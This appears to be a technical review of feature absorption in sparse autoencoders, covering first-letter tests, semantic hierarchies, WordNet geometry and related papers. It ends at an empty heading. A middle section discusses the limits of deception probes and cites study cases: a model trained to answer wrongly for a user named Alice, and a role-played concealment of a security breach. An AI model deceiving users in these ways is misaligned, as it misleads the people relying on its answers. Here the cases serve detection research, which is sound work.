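The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* repeated the first-letter test on 36 of SAEBench's autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens. Its probes identified the first letter with 0.958 accuracy. It counted a token as absorbed only if the letter latents did not activate and another latent supplied at least 40 per cent of the letter's direction, with a cosine of at least 0.025.

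Under this rule, absorption was again higher in wider and sparser autoencoders. In Top-K autoencoders, which allow a fixed number of active latents, it reached 22 to 32 per cent with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 20 to 40. At an L0 of 160 or more, it never exceeded 2.4 per cent. Absorption never exceeded 7.8 per cent in the ReLU autoencoders, which had the worst absorption scores in SAEBench.

The low rates do not mean that the ReLU autoencoders represented letters well. In those with an L0 below about 50, the letter latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of the letter's tokens, but no other latent absorbed the tokens they missed, so the strict rule recorded little absorption. The SAEBench formula may have given a worse score because it adds up small contributions from many latents.

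The study also found that the letter latents often represented something slightly different from a first letter. The latent chosen for each letter was the narrowest one that fired on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. Many of these latents also fired on tokens with the letter in second place. The latent for B also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", apparently because the second word inside each name starts with B, and would be better described as "B near the start". Absorption accounted for only 19 per cent of the tokens that the chosen latents missed. Other misses included Indonesian verbs whose first letter the language model itself represents only weakly.

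The most important result is evidence against the standard explanation, which treats absorbing latents as children of the letter latent. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents fired mainly on tokens where the letter latent also fired. This is weak evidence on its own, because absorption would also stop the letter latent from firing on a true child's tokens. The stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fired did not start with the letter.

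In one autoencoder, the main S latent missed 682 test tokens, and one other latent absorbed 306 of them. That latent fires on the letter sequence "st" wherever it appears, including in "RestController", and only 56 per cent of its tokens start with S. Other absorbing latents represent a word together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar", "hjem" and "zuhause". The first three start with H, but "zuhause" does not, so this concept is not a child of "starts with H".

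*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* concludes that absorption happens when two concepts overlap and the autoencoder uses the more specific one on the tokens they share. This fits the toy experiments in which absorption appeared even though the child feature sometimes occurred without its parent. It also makes "short" an unusually clean case, because all its variants start with S. A latent that absorbs another's direction may represent a child of the other's concept or a concept that only partly overlaps with it.

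## What first letters have that abstract concepts lack

Karvonen and colleagues explain absorption with conceptual examples, such as pigs being mammals and red being a colour, but like most researchers, they measure it on first letters. Whether their results also apply to concepts depends on how similar conceptual hierarchies are to first-letter ones, and the two differ in almost every property that makes the first-letter test easy to run.

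| Property | First letters | Semantic hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| The string alone settles membership | Yes | Only for a few closed lists, such as weekdays |
| Membership is the same in every context | Yes | Often not, since "apple" can mean a fruit or a company |
| Classes are exclusive and exhaustive | Yes, 26 of them | No, a dolphin is both a mammal and a predator |
| Depth | One level in the test | Several levels |
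| Children | Mostly single tokens | Often phrases or large classes of words |
| The parent is unrelated to the child's meaning | Yes | No |
| A prompt makes the model use the feature | Yes, with a one-token answer | Sometimes, and several answers may be right |
| A probe detects the parent almost perfectly | Yes, in Gemma 2 2B | Varies, and a high score may come from a correlate |

A token has only one first letter, so the 2024 test could compare the logit of the right letter with the average of the other 25, all of which are certain to be wrong. Abstract concepts can overlap, as when "mammal", "animal" and "carnivore" are all correct for a dog, and the result would then depend on which of them the researcher left out of the comparison.

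The incentive to absorb grows with the number of levels in a hierarchy. Suppose a model represents *elephant*, *mammal* and *animal* as three perpendicular directions of length 1. With a separate latent for each, the activations on an elephant add up to 3. A single latent that points along the sum of the three directions needs an activation of only √3, or about 1.73. This reduces the total activation by 1.27, compared with 0.59 when there are only two levels. A mammal latent can also absorb *animal* on other mammals, so the animal latent might fire only on birds, fish and other non-mammals. If the elephant and mammal latents both supplied part of the missing *animal* direction, the 2024 test might record no absorption, because it required one latent to dominate.

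When a child feature corresponds to a single token, the researcher can record the activation at that token. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues found are roughly token-aligned, meaning they fire on variants of one token, such as "Snake", "SNAKE" and "snakes". "Polar bear" is harder because a model that processes text from left to right computes its activations at "polar" without access to "bear". A misleading answer may run for several paragraphs with no single token where a deception feature should be present.

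Spelling is also almost independent of meaning, which makes the evidence easier to interpret. The meaning of "short" has nothing to do with the letter S, so finding the S direction in the decoder of a latent for "short" suggests that the latent has absorbed it. If the decoder of an elephant latent contains some of the *animal* direction, the latent may have absorbed *animal*, or the two directions may overlap because elephants have much in common with other animals.

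### A false case of absorption

Suppose the parent is *fruit*, and "apple" occurs 1,000 times in a sample of text, 300 of them as the name of the company. A perfect fruit latent fires on the other 700. A researcher who labels by word, as the first-letter test does, marks all 1,000 as fruit, so the latent appears to miss 30 per cent of them.

The rest of the test can turn this labelling error into apparent absorption. The researcher trains a probe on data in which 300 company activations are labelled as fruit, so the probe's direction may include what the two senses share and some of the company sense. The probe then classifies many of the 300 as fruit, matching their labels. On these tokens the fruit latent is inactive, while a latent for technology companies is active and points partly along the probe. The word "short" showed the same pattern. If all 300 tokens meet the test's criteria for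 absorption, the measured rate for "apple" is 30 per cent, although the true rate is zero.

The formal definition depends on the labels in the same way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* says that absorption occurs when

μ(C ∩ Pᶜ) > 0

Here C is the set of inputs that belong to the child concept, Pᶜ is the set on which the parent latent does not fire, and μ measures how much of the data lies in a set. C and Pᶜ overlap on 300 tokens if C contains every "apple", but not at all if C contains only those that refer to the fruit. When the concept is a first letter, there is no doubt about which inputs belong in C.

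An ablation might expose the mistake. If the model is asked what kind of thing an apple is and answers "fruit", switching off the company latent should make little difference. But that prompt fixes the sense of "apple", so the ablation tests a different activation from the 300 in the sample. The SAEBench version of the test doesn't include an ablation.

Averaging over many words reduces the error, but perhaps not by enough. If "apple" is the only ambiguous word in a sample of 10,000 fruit tokens, it adds 3 percentage points to the absorption rate. That is more than the total rate that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* measured on first letters in Top-K autoencoders with an L0 of 160 or more.

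*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tests autoencoders on words with more than one meaning. The test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. In half of the pairs the word changes meaning, as "space" does between astronauts in outer space and the space between someone's teeth. An autoencoder does well if its most active latent changes when the meaning changes and otherwise stays the same. Under word-level labels, some of this correct behaviour would count as a failure to fire. Dalili and Mahdavi faced this problem when choosing latents to steer a model towards month names, and they kept "May" and "March" only where the words referred to dates.

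Labelling every occurrence in context would remove the false cases, but it would also give the annotator discretion over what the concept includes. Suppose the fruit latent does not activate on "apple pie". One annotator may call this absorption, while another may decide that a pie is a dish and not a fruit. Anyone who keeps adjusting the concept to fit the latent will never find absorption. This problem doesn't arise with first letters, because "short" starts with S under any sensible definition.

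### When a probe finds a correlate

Probes work well for spelling because words that start with S appear in every kind of text. Words for fruit are especially common in recipes and shopping lists, so a probe trained to separate them from randomly chosen tokens can score well by detecting food in general. Testing the probe on held-out tokens from the same text won't reveal the problem, because those tokens contain the same correlation.

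Such a probe can produce a high absorption score even when every latent works properly. Suppose an activation has 6 units along the probe's direction from a fruit latent and 4 from a food latent. Both latents fire correctly, but the food latent is outside the set chosen for *fruit*, so the SAEBench formula gives 4/(4 + 6), or 0.4. Using other foods as the negative examples would fix this case, but the researcher has to think of each correlate beforehand, and abstract concepts have many.

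A deception probe may learn to detect talk about deception instead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss taking labels from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. An explicit statement of deceptive intent is fairly clear evidence. But if researchers rely on such statements, every positive example contains language about deceiving someone, and a probe that detects only this language will get a perfect score. It would miss a model that deceives without writing down its intention, and that model would also be mislabeled as honest.

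### When a deception latent should fire

The larger problem with deception is that people don't agree on the labels. Smith and colleagues focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labeling an output as deceptive in this sense requires knowing what the model believes and what it is trying to do. They argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, and show how several existing examples fall short.

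In one case, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. This could be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, with no attempt to make Alice believe anything. In another, from the honesty benchmark MASK, the prompt casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility and gives it a breach to conceal. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the visiting president that everything was secure, which MASK would label dishonest, but it also described its own posture and gaze, as if it were writing fiction. In a third case, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was so hard to convince otherwise that they think the prompt may have changed what it believed, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest answer.

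If a deception latent does not activate in any of the three cases, it might have large gaps or it might be working perfectly. Reading the transcripts does not settle which, whereas reading a sentence containing "apple" usually shows which sense is meant. Annotators could have all the same facts and still disagree, so adding more of them would not necessarily help. They could adopt a rule, such as never counting role-play as deception, but the measured absorption rate would then depend on the rule as well as on the autoencoder.

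Asking the model doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that is keeping up a lie may also lie about whether it is lying. There is no similar reason to expect a false answer about the first letter of "dog".

A model may not even have a single deception feature. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another. The program needs no component for these attacks, since each one may come out of its search for good moves. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behaviour with no common internal cause, and Smith and colleagues expect this of the simpler, reflexive kinds. If they are right, a general deception latent could miss these cases without any absorption, because there is no parent direction for a more specific latent to absorb.

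### Why absorption should still occur

These differences don't affect the mechanism behind absorption. The proof requires only a penalty on active latents and a child feature that never occurs without its parent. *Elephant* and *animal* meet the second condition as well as "short" and "starts with S" do, provided that the model represents *animal* whenever it represents *elephant*. For first letters, researchers can check this token by token with a probe, but for animals they must partly assume it.

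In a 2024 forum discussion of the first results, one reader worried that spelling might be too odd a case for the findings to transfer, though the reader found it somewhat reassuring that real autoencoders have first-letter latents. The reader asked what else would make a good test. One of the researchers expected absorption wherever a common feature occurs together with rarer ones, and suggested testing parts of speech. Latents for "dogs" and "cats", for example, might absorb the direction of a general noun latent. The researcher added that this needed experiments, and that for a concept like deception nobody had strong ground truth about when a latent should fire.

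A second researcher suggested meta-SAEs, which are autoencoders trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder. Meta-SAEs had already broken some latents down into parts that looked like broader concepts. The researcher hoped they would reveal absorption of a property that nobody knew the model represented, something a test that starts from labels could not discover.

The researchers had also seen a few cases of absorbing latents that tracked something broader than one word. One latent fired on "assistance" and more weakly on "help", and it had absorbed both "starts with A" and "starts with H". They described such cases as rare, but suspected that this was because absorption is easiest to find when the absorbing latent tracks a single token. Later evidence that absorbing latents often track letter sequences or translations fits this suspicion.

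### Rates and rankings on concept families

Even if absorption occurs in semantic hierarchies, the numbers from first-letter tests may not apply there. Under an L1 penalty, absorption reduces the penalty in proportion to how often parent and child occur together, which varies between pairs. Dalili and Mahdavi provide the most direct comparison, because they tested both first letters and semantic concepts on the same autoencoders. They trained three standard designs with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 small. The semantic tests covered ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, with 4 to 16 members each. The table gives the average absorption score in per cent, including partial absorption.

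| L0 | Test | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | First letters | 11.6 | 9.1 | 17.9 |
| 60 | Concept families | 49.2 | 48.8 | 32.0 |
| 120 | First letters | 21.7 | 25.3 | 37.5 |
| 120 | Concept families | 52.7 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| 240 | First letters | 23.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 |
| 240 | Concept families | 54.3 | 65.9 | 59.4 |

Absorption scores were higher for concept families than for first letters in every comparison, which supports the prediction that absorption is not limited to spelling. But the difference ranges from about a seventh to more than fivefold, so no fixed factor converts one score into the other. Much of the difference also disappears under Dalili and Mahdavi's stricter definition, which counts only tokens on which all the main latents are inactive and another latent supplies at least 40 per cent of the direction. Under that definition, TopK at an L0 of 120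 scored 22.8 per cent on letters and 25.0 per cent on families, while Matryoshka scored lower on families (25.2 per cent) than on letters (35.0 per cent).

The ranking of designs changes too. Matryoshka autoencoders had the most absorption on letters at all three levels of sparsity, but the least on concept families at an L0 of 60 or 120. This result is somewhat fragile, because it does not hold at an L0 of 240 and TopK's family score at 120 has a standard deviation of 18 points across three training runs. The letter ranking is also unstable, since Matryoshka autoencoders had the least absorption when Karvonen and colleagues tested them on Gemma 2 2B.

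The two tests differ in their text as well as their concepts. Dalili and Mahdavi tested letters on words in a fixed spelling prompt, but they took the members of each family from ordinary text, where a word can appear in the wrong sense. Some of the higher family scores could therefore come from this "apple" error.

Dalili and Mahdavi's design replaces single latents with groups that fire together. At an L0 of 30, reducing the groups from six latents to two cut first-letter absorption from 14.9 to 7.7 per cent but raised family absorption from 7.9 to 19.3 per cent. Someone who tuned the design on letters alone would have chosen groups of two. Part of the conflict may come from the scoring, because they scored individual latents on letters but whole groups on families, and a wider group that counts as one unit leaves less for other units to absorb.

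Rankings also differ in the test of word senses. Minegishi and colleagues found that ReLU autoencoders did best and TopK autoencoders worst, but ReLU autoencoders had the worst absorption scores in SAEBench. The two tests measure different things on different models, so the results don't contradict each other, but an autoencoder that scores well on spelling isn't necessarily good in general.

### Thresholds and layers

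The rule for detecting splits, a rise of more than 0.03 in F1, works when a letter divides into two large parts, such as capital and lower-case L. Now suppose that a semantic parent has no general latent and has split completely into 40 equally common children, each with a perfect latent of its own. With k of these latents, recall is k/40 and precision is 1, so

F1 = 2k/(40 + k)

After the twelfth latent, adding another gains less than 0.03, and the SAEBench version stops at ten regardless. The remaining 30 latents are then treated as outside the split. They fire on three-quarters of the parent's tokens and their decoders contain the parent's direction, so a complete split can look like massive absorption.

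The cosine threshold of 0.025 has a similar weakness. The absorbing latents in the spelling test usually had a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15, well above the threshold. But about a quarter of random directions would also pass it in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, compared with a ninth in Gemma 2 2B. Related concepts such as *zoo* and *animal* could pass it in a model of any size, because their directions may overlap even without absorption.

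The best layers to test may also differ. Gemma 2 2B has clear first-letter latents at layer 0, since spelling is a fixed property of the token. Meaning often depends on the surrounding words, which the model takes in gradually. Minegishi and colleagues found that autoencoders on deeper layers of GPT-2 small were generally better at assigning different latents to different senses of a word. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found signs of semantic families at layers 6 and 11 of Pythia-160M but not at layer 3, although it uses "absorption" to mean children merging into a shared direction. In a semantic test on early layers, a feature the model has not yet computed could look like one the autoencoder failed to represent.

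A remedy that works for spelling may not work for meaning. One participant in the forum discussion suggested giving the autoencoder a fixed correction for each token, so that the latents would not have to store information available from the token alone. But the participant added that this would help only when the absorbing latent tracks a token, and would work less well for anything more abstract.

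### Concepts between spelling and deception

Some concepts have clear criteria for membership, as first letters do, but are more closely tied to meaning. Using these concepts would let researchers change a few properties of the test at a time and see which affect the result.

Punctuation is the smallest step from first letters toward abstract concepts. A program can label punctuation marks from the string, and most are single tokens. Punctuation also has more than one level, since an opening bracket is a kind of bracket and a bracket is a kind of punctuation mark. A test on punctuation could show whether absorption gets worse at deeper levels of the hierarchy, without any doubt about the labels.

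Weekdays, unlike first letters, are grouped by meaning. There are only seven, their names are rarely ambiguous, and a prompt can get the model to produce one as a single token. But they may not behave like seven separate children. In Mistral-7B, another open model, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the names of days and months lie on rings, and that moving an activation around a ring changes which name the model predicts. An autoencoder can cover a ring with many overlapping latents. They identified 77 latents that responded to the names of months, and the 12 that contributed most supplied only 28 per cent of the activation. A latent might therefore be silent because it covers a different part of the ring. Dalili and Mahdavi's absorption scores average weekdays with nine other families, so they don't show whether weekdays alone behave more like letters or animals.

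Researchers could use chemical elements to measure the labelling error. The list is closed and has official subgroups such as the noble gases. Some names have one meaning, like "helium", while "lead" and "mercury" have several. Researchers could measure absorption twice, first labelling every occurrence of "lead" as an element and then only the occurrences that refer to the metal. The difference between the two rates would show how much of the apparent absorption comes from word-level labels. Many of the unambiguous names are rare words that split into several tokens, so the test would have to control for frequency and length.

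## Tests that borrow a human taxonomy: WordNet, geography and species

Researchers can look in a model for a hierarchy that people have already written down, such as WordNet or the classification of species. This is a compromise between testing first letters, which have perfect labels but little to do with meaning, and testing deception, which matters far more but has no agreed labels. The taxonomy already places *mammal* under *animal*, but it doesn't show how the two should be related inside the model, so each test also needs a prediction about that. Much of the dispute over these tests is about whether the prediction could hold for reasons unrelated to hierarchy.

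### The right angle between parent and child

The best-known prediction comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They study the last step of a language model, which takes the dot product of the final activation with a vector for each vocabulary token (the token's unembedding). The larger the dot product, the more likely the token is to come next. For each concept, they collect the tokens it applies to, so the set for *mammal* includes "dog", "cats" and "Tiger". One concept is subordinate to another if its set lies inside the other's.

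Their argument starts from what an *animal* vector should do. Adding it to the activation should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't make mammals more likely relative to birds, or it would be a mixture of *animal* and *mammal*. Every animal word must therefore have the same dot product with the vector, and all other words a dot product of zero. If a is the vector for *animal* and m the vector for *mammal*, Park and colleagues prove that

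a · (m − a) = 0

The *mammal* vector is then the *animal* vector plus a perpendicular part that separates mammals from other animals. If both parts have length 1, the *mammal* vector has length √2 and lies at 45 degrees to the *animal* vector.

The result holds only after a change of coordinates. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post about this line of work, gives the formula:

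g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

Here γ(y) is the unembedding of token y, and E[γ] and Cov(γ) are the mean and covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. This step, called whitening, rescales the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction.

In this geometry, a perfectly accurate *mammal* vector contains the whole *animal* vector. In the four-feature experiment, a fully absorbing child latent also added both the parent's direction and the child's. The parent's direction in a child latent's decoder is therefore a sign of absorption only if the parent latent also fails to fire.

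Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and found the predicted right angles. Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) presented the same work at a conference and added that the cosine similarities between the vectors reflect how far apart the concepts are in WordNet.

### Right angles between meaningless categories

Another forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the analysis on emotions and on five categories of random words, one of which began with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found right angles in both. Even *joy* and *sadness* seemed perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The post's explanation was that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

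That explanation doesn't fit the formula. If a and m are perpendicular and equally long, then a · (m − a) equals −|a|², and the angle between a and m − a is 135 degrees. Park replied that pairing concepts with random parents did give nonzero cosines, and pointed out that the post didn't include an estimated vector for *joy*. With that vector included, the cosine between *sadness* and the difference between *sadness* and *joy* was 0.68, which is far from a right angle.

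But Park agreed that the first version of the paper had too few baselines, and one added later revealed a more serious problem, which is that meaningless pairs of concepts also produced right angles. This baseline shuffled the unembeddings among the tokens, which turned each concept into a random list of words but kept the child's list inside the parent's. A child might be {dog, sandwich, running} and its parent {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond}.

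A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the six words have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the parent with itself is 6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/6. The dot product of the child with the parent is 3 × 1/3 × 1/6, also 1/6. The difference is zero, so the shared words alone produce the right angle.

Park therefore estimated parent and child vectors from separate words. The right angles disappeared for the shuffled lists but remained for the real concepts. This is the best evidence that the geometry is related to meaning.

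A model may not need any machinery for hierarchy to reproduce WordNet's structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* observes that words close together in WordNet appear together more often. For example, "tree" appears more often with "plant" than with "organism". From this the paper predicts that the main directions of variation should separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small taxonomy of organisms, the first split should separate animals from plants, and later splits should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The paper found this order both in Gemma 2B's unembeddings and in word2vec, a much simpler system that learns only from which words occur near one another. WordNet's structure can therefore appear in a model's vocabulary even if the model has no *animal* feature that becomes active when it reads "dog".

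### A linear map from child to parent

Unembeddings are also fixed vectors for single tokens, so they can't show how a model represents "Babe Ruth" in a sentence. Sakata and colleagues instead tested activations in four models, using hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics.

For a pair such as Tokyo and Japan, the method takes the activation at the last token of "Tokyo" in an earlier layer and the activation for "Japan" in a later layer. It calculates how small changes to the Tokyo activation would change the Japan activation, then averages the results over many pairs. This gives one linear map for each domain and level. Running the map backwards turns each parent's activation into a direction among the child activations. The predicted parent of a new child is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation.

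Sakata and colleagues fitted and tested the maps on different branches so that memorized answers would not help. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. Average accuracy was between 0.74 and 0.84, depending on the model. It fell to between 0.007 and 0.018 when they shuffled the correct answers among parents in the same domain and at the same level. The maps had therefore learned more than the general difference between, say, a city and a country.

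High accuracy means that a child's activation contains enough information to identify its parent. The same could be true of a country and its currency, so the shuffle does not show that models treat "is a kind of" or "is part of" differently from other relations. Sakata and colleagues built on a method that earlier researchers had used for facts such as which instrument Miles Davis plays.

Their editing experiments are closer to a test of hierarchy. In one example, they changed the representation of Tiberias, a city in Israel, so that the model ranked Morocco above Israel as its country. The same edit also made the model rank Northern Africa above Western Asia and Africa above Asia. Across the places tested on Llama 3.1 8B, such edits changed the country in 30 per cent of cases, the region in 56 per cent and the continent in 63 per cent. The continent changed about twice as often as the country,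 so the continent changes can't all result from country changes.

Research topics, the most abstract of the five domains, gave the weakest results. Accuracy was 53 to 69 per cent, but edits produced the intended parent in only 12 to 19 per cent of cases. All five hierarchies gave each child exactly one parent, although abstract concepts rarely have just one.

### When one parent latent costs less than several children

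Neither of these tests involves autoencoders, so they can't show whether a dictionary of latents preserves the hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict this from the cost of each option. In their model, v is the direction of a parent such as *fruit*, and each child adds its own perpendicular direction, scaled by a number α. If k children are present at once, the activation is

x = kv + α(r₁ + … + r_k)

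An autoencoder can use one latent for each child. This reconstructs x perfectly, and with a penalty of λ for each active latent it costs λk. Alternatively, it can use a single latent for v. This costs only λ in penalties, but it loses all the child directions, which adds a squared error of α²k. The two options cost the same when

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

When λ is above this threshold, the single parent latent gives a lower loss than the child latents. For example, if α is 0.5 and three children are present, the threshold is 0.375. With λ at 0.3, the loss is 0.9 for the child latents and 1.05 for the parent latent. With λ at 0.5, it is 1.5 for the child latents and 1.25 for the parent latent.

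The formula has no solution when k is 1, because a single child latent then always gives a lower loss. This limits how much the theory can explain about ordinary taxonomies, since a token that refers to an apple doesn't usually refer to a banana as well. But several siblings can be present together if an activation summarises a longer passage, such as a shopping list.

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for a parent direction that replaces its children, the reverse of its meaning in first-letter tests. They distinguish three senses:

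| Sense | Question | Does the threshold predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the dictionary | Is there a latent aligned with the parent? | Yes |
| Firing on one input | Does a child latent fire when several children are present? | No |
| Skipped members | Does a latent fire on every member of its concept? | No |

First-letter tests measure skipped members, and other researchers have credited Matryoshka autoencoders with reducing absorption in that sense. Zhang and colleagues expect Matryoshka training to lower the threshold to α², or 0.25 in the example above, which would make a parent latent more likely to replace its children. Matryoshka training could therefore reduce one kind of absorption while increasing another.

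On artificial data, the formula predicted the transition to within 15 per cent in all 30 settings. That check only compared the calculated loss of the two options, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't show how autoencoders behave. In real autoencoders trained on similar data, the transition came close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside child latents.

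### A failed prediction and its replacement

For the test on a language model, Zhang and colleagues set their measure and their criterion for success in advance. They selected 50 WordNet families, each with 4 to 10 single-token children, and ran the children through Pythia-160M and an autoencoder with 32,768 latents. For each family, they found the latent that was strongest on the most inputs and recorded its share of the inputs. They took a high share to mean that one direction had replaced the children. They expected families with a higher threshold to have a lower share, so they required a rank correlation of −0.6 or below between the two.

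The correlation was +0.41, which Zhang and colleagues traced to family size. They could not observe how many children were active at once, so they used the number of children in the family, K, in the formula instead. The factor K/(K − 1) is 1.33 for a family of four and 1.11 for a family of ten. The share also depends on family size, because even if every child has its own strongest latent, one of them still accounts for 1/K of the inputs, which is 25 per cent in a family of four and 10 per cent in a family of ten. Small families therefore scored higher on both measures.

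The prediction still failed when Zhang and colleagues removed the effect of family size. The correlation fell to +0.14 when they controlled for K, and close to zero when they subtracted the 1/K baseline from the share. Replications on another part of Pythia-160M and on the larger Pythia-410M also failed, with correlations of +0.12 and +0.49. They accept that the theory itself may not transfer to real models.

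They then developed a measure for whole families, which they call the gap:

gap = s_parent − average of s_child

Each score s is the similarity between a direction calculated from the model's activations and the autoencoder's decoder directions. They chose the details of the procedure on the original families, using the family's average activation as the parent direction at layer 6 and a principal component at layer 11. When they controlled for family size, the gap's correlation with the threshold was −0.681 at layer 6 and −0.933 at layer 11. They then applied the same procedure to 75 new families at layer 6 and 41 at layer 11, and the correlations were −0.605 and −0.914.

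As a control, they replaced each family's children with children from other families. None of 500 such random groupings gave as strong a correlation as the real grouping. This is much better evidence than the original families alone, because the procedure could not have been adapted to the new families.

Still, the gap and the threshold are probably related partly by construction. Once family size is controlled for, the threshold varies only with α², which measures how far the children's activations spread around the parent direction. The gap uses directions from the same activations. Consider a dictionary with a perfect latent for every child and none for the parent. Each child score is 1. If the parent score is the similarity to the nearest latent, it is 1/√(1 + α²), so the gap is

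1/√(1 + α²) − 1

This is −0.11 when α² is 0.25 and −0.29 when α² is 1. The gap falls whenever the threshold rises, so the correlation is perfectly negative in a dictionary that never replaces children with a parent.

The random groupings don't rule this out. Unrelated words all lie far apart, so α² would vary less between random groups than between real families. Even a built-in relationship would then produce a weaker correlation. A more informative control would apply the same procedure to a dictionary known to contain only child latents.

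Zhang and colleagues also added the parent and child directions to the model's activations at layer 6. Both kinds increased the model's preference for the parent category by the same median amount, 0.0523, while random directions had almost no effect. The directions are therefore related to the family, but this experiment didn't distinguish the parent direction from the child directions.

### Letter prefixes beside cities and species

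In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) directly compared spelling and meaning by testing three hierarchies on the same autoencoders. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders in nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million texts.

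| Hierarchy | Inputs | Source of labels | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 200,000 common English words | First letter and first two letters | 26 letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Geography | 69,182 cities | GeoNames, a database of places | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Species | 382,781 names for 123,495 species | GBIF, a biodiversity database | 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders, 276 families, 43 genera |

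For each category, Peng and colleagues chose the single latent and firing threshold with the best F1 on one half of the data, then measured F1 on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, average F1 was highest with either 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Larger autoencoders also recovered both members of more parent-child pairs. In this respect, results on spelling were a good guide to results on meaning, because larger autoencoders still represented first letters as well as two-letter prefixes, and continents as well as countries.

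The labels are less comparable than the results suggest. Peng and colleagues could find a word's first letter by embedding the word alone, but when they embedded only a city's name, no autoencoder of any size reliably detected the continent. They had to embed a question, such as "what continent is [city] in". City names are also ambiguous, since there is a Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts.

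The species test partly measures whether a latent responds to particular words in a name. A scientific name begins with the genus, so any latent that responds to the word "Quercus" can find oaks without representing what an oak is. Scientific names make up about a third of the inputs, and many common names also contain a word for the group, such as "beetle" or "oak". A category needed at least 100 species to be included, so the 43 genera are all very large, and comparisons between genera and families leave out smaller genera.

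F1 also doesn't measure absorption, because it falls when a latent misses members of its category for any reason.

### Why lost parents return

Averages can hide a parent that disappears and comes back. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for several letters in the Gemini autoencoders. The table shows the share of words, in per cent, on which the best latent for words starting with "a" fired:

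| Latents in the autoencoder | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words | "ah" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96 | 88 | 99 | 100 |
| 2,048 | 24 | 34 | 39 | 100 |
| 131,072 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 100 |

In the autoencoder with 2,048 latents, "ab", "ap" and "as" each had its own latent, and these latents' decoders contained some of the "a" direction. This pattern is known as absorption in first-letter tests. In the largest autoencoder, the "a" latent fired on nearly all the words again, even though the two-letter latents remained.

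Their explanation treats features as atoms and the latents of small autoencoders as molecules. Suppose a family consists of a parent feature, *pet*, and its children, *dog* and *cat*. With only one latent available for the family, the autoencoder learns a mixture of all three features, which fires on every pet. With two, it learns *pet plus dog* and *pet plus cat*, so no latent fires on every pet. With three, it can represent each feature separately, so one latent again fires on every pet.

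Peng and colleagues also varied the limit on active latents, from 32 in the smallest autoencoders to 128 in the largest. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit may be the main cause of splitting. This agrees with the first-letter tests on Gemma 2 2B, where absorption was lower at higher L0. The parents might therefore have returned because of the looser limit rather than the larger dictionary.

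The examples of lost parents are all letters. For continents and groups of species, Peng and colleagues report averages, which generally rose with size but don't show whether individual semantic parents disappear at intermediate sizes.

The theory behind the experiments assumes that every activation is a sum of a few atomic features. Peng and colleagues prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the atoms should still recover the most common ones, if the limit on active latents is set correctly. The theory makes two other predictions, and the experiments supported both reasonably well. About 70 per cent of the decoder directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. Between 26 and 59 per cent had a match in an autoencoder trained on different data.

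A further theorem extends this to hierarchies and implies that a large enough autoencoder recovers parents and children together. This seems to contradict the proof that absorption costs less than representing the two separately, but the assumptions differ. Peng and colleagues set a fixed limit on active latents, so there is no reward for using fewer than the limit allows. They also allow a child feature to be stronger than its parent. If the child latent supplies δ times its own strength of the parent's direction, the parent latent has to supply the rest:

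parent latent's activation = parent's strength − δ × child's strength

With a parent at 0.3, a child at 0.8 and δ at 0.5, the result is −0.1. Latents can't have negative activations, so absorption would make the reconstruction worse on that input. In the four-feature experiment, both features always had a strength of 1, and this never happened. Whether large autoencoders keep their parent features may therefore depend on how strongly real models represent *animal* when the text is about an elephant, and neither proof covers this. Peng and colleagues tested only vectors for whole texts, and suggest repeating the work on activations inside language models.

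### Relations that no taxonomy lists

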